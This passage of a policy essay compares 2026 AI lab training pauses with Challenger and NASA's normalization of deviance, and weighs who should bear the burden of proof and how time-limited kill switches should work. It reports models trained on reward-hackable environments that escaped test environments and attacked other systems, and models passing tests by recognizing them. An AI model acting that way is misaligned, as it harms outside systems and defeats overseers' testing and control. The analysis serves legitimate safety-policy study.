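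The August pause drew a similar complaint. Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, quoted people online who asked what evidence they could see besides OpenAI's own judgment. Some suspected that laboratories would start citing safety to explain stopping training runs that had gone badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and a company trying to impress investors would have little reason to announce a pause that displeases them. But outsiders cannot rule this out if a company publishes its conclusion without the test it set itself.

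### Who compares AI to Challenger

The philosopher Huw Price made the comparison three years before these pauses, in reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. By the same reasoning, he thinks anyone who wants to dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe should bear a very heavy burden of proof.

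Price uses Challenger mainly as a lesson in how not to treat experts, and he concedes that the AI case is different. Boisjoly and his colleagues knew the failing part well, whereas scientists who warn about AI are mostly worried about systems that nobody has built. NASA also had institutions for weighing a warning, even though they failed. The shuttle carried seven people, while an AI catastrophe might kill everyone. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. No developer could use its track record to show that it meets this limit or the ones that Wasil and colleagues propose.

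He also answers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since people can always imagine a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. That is fair, but it makes his argument depend on those estimates, and he acknowledges that major figures are on both sides.

His principle is most convincing as a rule about what deserves attention. Investigating a danger usually takes little effort, as photographing Columbia's wing would have. Stopping can mean giving up a great deal, so a probability of disaster that easily justifies an investigation may not justify a pause.

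In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies with NASA before Challenger, the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island before its partial meltdown in 1979, and Boeing before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. In all three cases they find pressure to produce, false comfort from past success, warnings that did not reach the right people, and weakening outside oversight. They argue that AI companies face all four at once. They also argue that the burden of proof in AI has already shifted in a way "structurally identical" to the shift at NASA, so that people arguing for caution must now overcome those arguing for speed.

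### Whether the burden has already shifted

Barkett and colleagues treat the shift at NASA as an established fact, but most of the evidence for it comes from Thiokol employees' accounts of what they felt, and NASA's written rule did not change. Their evidence about AI companies is even weaker. Three of the four works they cite for the shift there appeared between 2014 and 2018, before any of these companies had a safety policy for frontier models, so they cannot show how the companies apply one.

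They acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence, and that the same facts would fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest looking at why the rules change. Companies that are learning should change their rules when they get new information about safety, whereas companies that are normalizing deviance should loosen them in response to competition.

By that test, the 2026 record is mixed. In February Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on whether it was well ahead of its competitors, which looks like normalization. From July onward, both companies adopted stricter monitoring and training rules after safety failures, and that looks more like learning.

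The companies' daily practice was also mixed. Before July, OpenAI applied its monitoring to the work it considered riskiest, not to every run in which a model used tools. In outside cyber tests, Anthropic relied largely on a single layer of defense, the correct configuration of the test environment. Both companies therefore went ahead with tests although nobody had shown that the models would stay inside the test environment. Anthropic also found that some staff had wrongly dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This is close to what Barkett and colleagues describe.

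Anthropic's April freeze required each repaired environment to pass a review before it could return to training, and OpenAI stopped work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do. Those decisions put the burden of proof on people who wanted to proceed. In 2026, the burden often rested on those who wanted to stop until something alarming turned up. It then shifted to those who wanted to proceed, and the company itself decided when they had met it. This shift may not last, since NASA also tightened its rules after Challenger and had relaxed some of them by the time it lost Columbia.

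### How an AI pause differs from a cold launch

Thiokol was asking for a delay of hours, after which warmer weather would have reduced the risk. Waiting does not make an AI model safer, and nobody can forecast how long the repairs will take. This is an argument against stopping indefinitely on thin evidence. It is a much weaker argument against the pauses of 2026, most of which lasted between 11 days and a few weeks. It is also a reason to say, at the start of a pause, what work would end it.

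The safeguards also require considerable computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the models being monitored. Unlike a day's delay, this extra computing continues after the pause ends.

NASA had no rival waiting to fly a shuttle in Challenger's place, whereas an AI company that pauses alone has competitors that may continue. This is a serious argument against a long solo pause in development, which may achieve little if the worry is that somebody will eventually build a system that people cannot control. But competition is a poor excuse for running an unsafe test. If the worry is that OpenAI's agents will break into another hospital's or company's computers during a test, OpenAI can remove that risk by stopping the test, whatever Anthropic does.

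Altman has tried to address the first problem. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement may be difficult. Anthropic says it wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down. Verification is the hard part because a company that cannot tell whether its rivals have stopped has a reason to keep going.

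Thiokol and Marshall were arguing about the same rubber O-ring, and engineers could have designed a test to settle much of the dispute. People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about how it would happen, which makes the burden of proof harder to meet for whoever bears it. An engineer who must prove danger cannot point to the part that will fail, and a developer who must prove safety cannot list every possible failure. Who bears the burden therefore matters even more than it did for Challenger.

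But some of the mechanisms are becoming clearer. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 real environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its isolated environment and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Cheating is unlikely to be the only cause of such behavior, as Anthropic stresses, but reviewers can reasonably require a developer to show that it has looked for environments like these and removed them.

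Unlike an O-ring, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. Suppose one model in five is unsafe, and safe models pass a test 95 percent of the time. If unsafe models pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass reduces the chance that a model is unsafe from 20 percent to about 3 percent. If unsafe models often recognize the test and pass 60 percent of the time, a pass reduces that chance only to about 14 percent, though a failure still raises it to about 67 percent.

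Bad results deserve more weight than good ones, which supports putting the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. But a badly designed test can exaggerate the danger. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, testers had told Claude it had no internet access when it did, and the company thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it attacked were real.

The possible losses and benefits from AI are both far larger than those from a shuttle launch, but multiplying both by a thousand does not change the result of the break-even formula. The case for caution is stronger with AI because waiting would only delay most of the benefits, whereas extinction would be permanent. But waiting also causes some permanent losses, such as the deaths of patients before a treatment exists. Unlike the shuttle's crew, who had chosen to fly, Hugging Face never agreed to take part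 in OpenAI's test. Making people prove that they are in danger is harder to justify when they are outsiders who did not agree to take part.

### Shutting down a system that people depend on

The 2026 pauses all gave the companies days or weeks to decide what to do next. An official may one day have only hours to decide, and the system may already be doing useful work. In August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A workable law would have to specify how to restart a system as well as how to shut it down.

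Suppose an AI system schedules staff and supplies for several hundred hospitals. At noon, its monitors show traffic that could mean the system is attacking other networks or could be a fault in the logs. Investigators need 12 hours to find out which, and the official thinks there is a 5 percent chance the attack is real. A real attack does 40 units of harm an hour. Shutting the system down does 5 units of harm at once, as hospitals switch to paper, and 1 more for every hour it stays off.

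| Rule | What happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on stopping | The system runs until investigators confirm an attack | 24 |
| Automatic halt that lapses after 12 hours unless renewed | The system is off during the investigation | 17 |
| Halt until the operator proves the system safe, which takes ten days | The system stays off even if the alarm was false | About 234 |
| No internet access for 12 hours, which does 3 units of harm and prevents 80 percent of the attack's | The system keeps scheduling | About 8 |

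The short halt is better than letting the system run whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 3.5 percent. An official who had to show that an attack was more likely than not would have to leave the system running even if the chance were 40 percent, when the expected harm of doing so would be 192. At a 5 percent chance, however, the open-ended halt is by far the worst choice. Requiring proof of safety makes sense before a launch, when the hospitals still have their old arrangements, but much less sense once they rely on the system.

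A shutdown can also be worse than the attack. If it did 50 units of harm an hour instead of 1, a complete halt would do 605 units of harm over the 12 hours, compared with 480 from an attack that was certain to happen. The official should then look for a narrower restriction. An attacker could also exploit an automatic halt, since faking the warning signs would be enough to take the hospitals offline.

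Halts with a time limit have ordinary precedents. US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes after a sharp fall in the market. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it or the other side consents. OpenAI's rule for security alerts differs because its 30 minutes are for staff to investigate before any pause, and the company's description sets no time limit on the pause itself.

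The hard case is when the 12 hours run out and investigators still do not know whether there was an attack. If the halt lapses then, the burden of proof is back on those who want to stop, and an operator could get the halt lifted by being slow to hand over its logs. The halt should continue until the operator has produced them. After that, the official should be able to renew it on reasonable suspicion, without proof of an attack, but should have to give a current reason each time. Mulloy's six waivers of the launch constraint show how easily a repeated decision becomes routine, and officials could renew a shutdown just as automatically. Having somebody else decide the second renewal would help prevent that.
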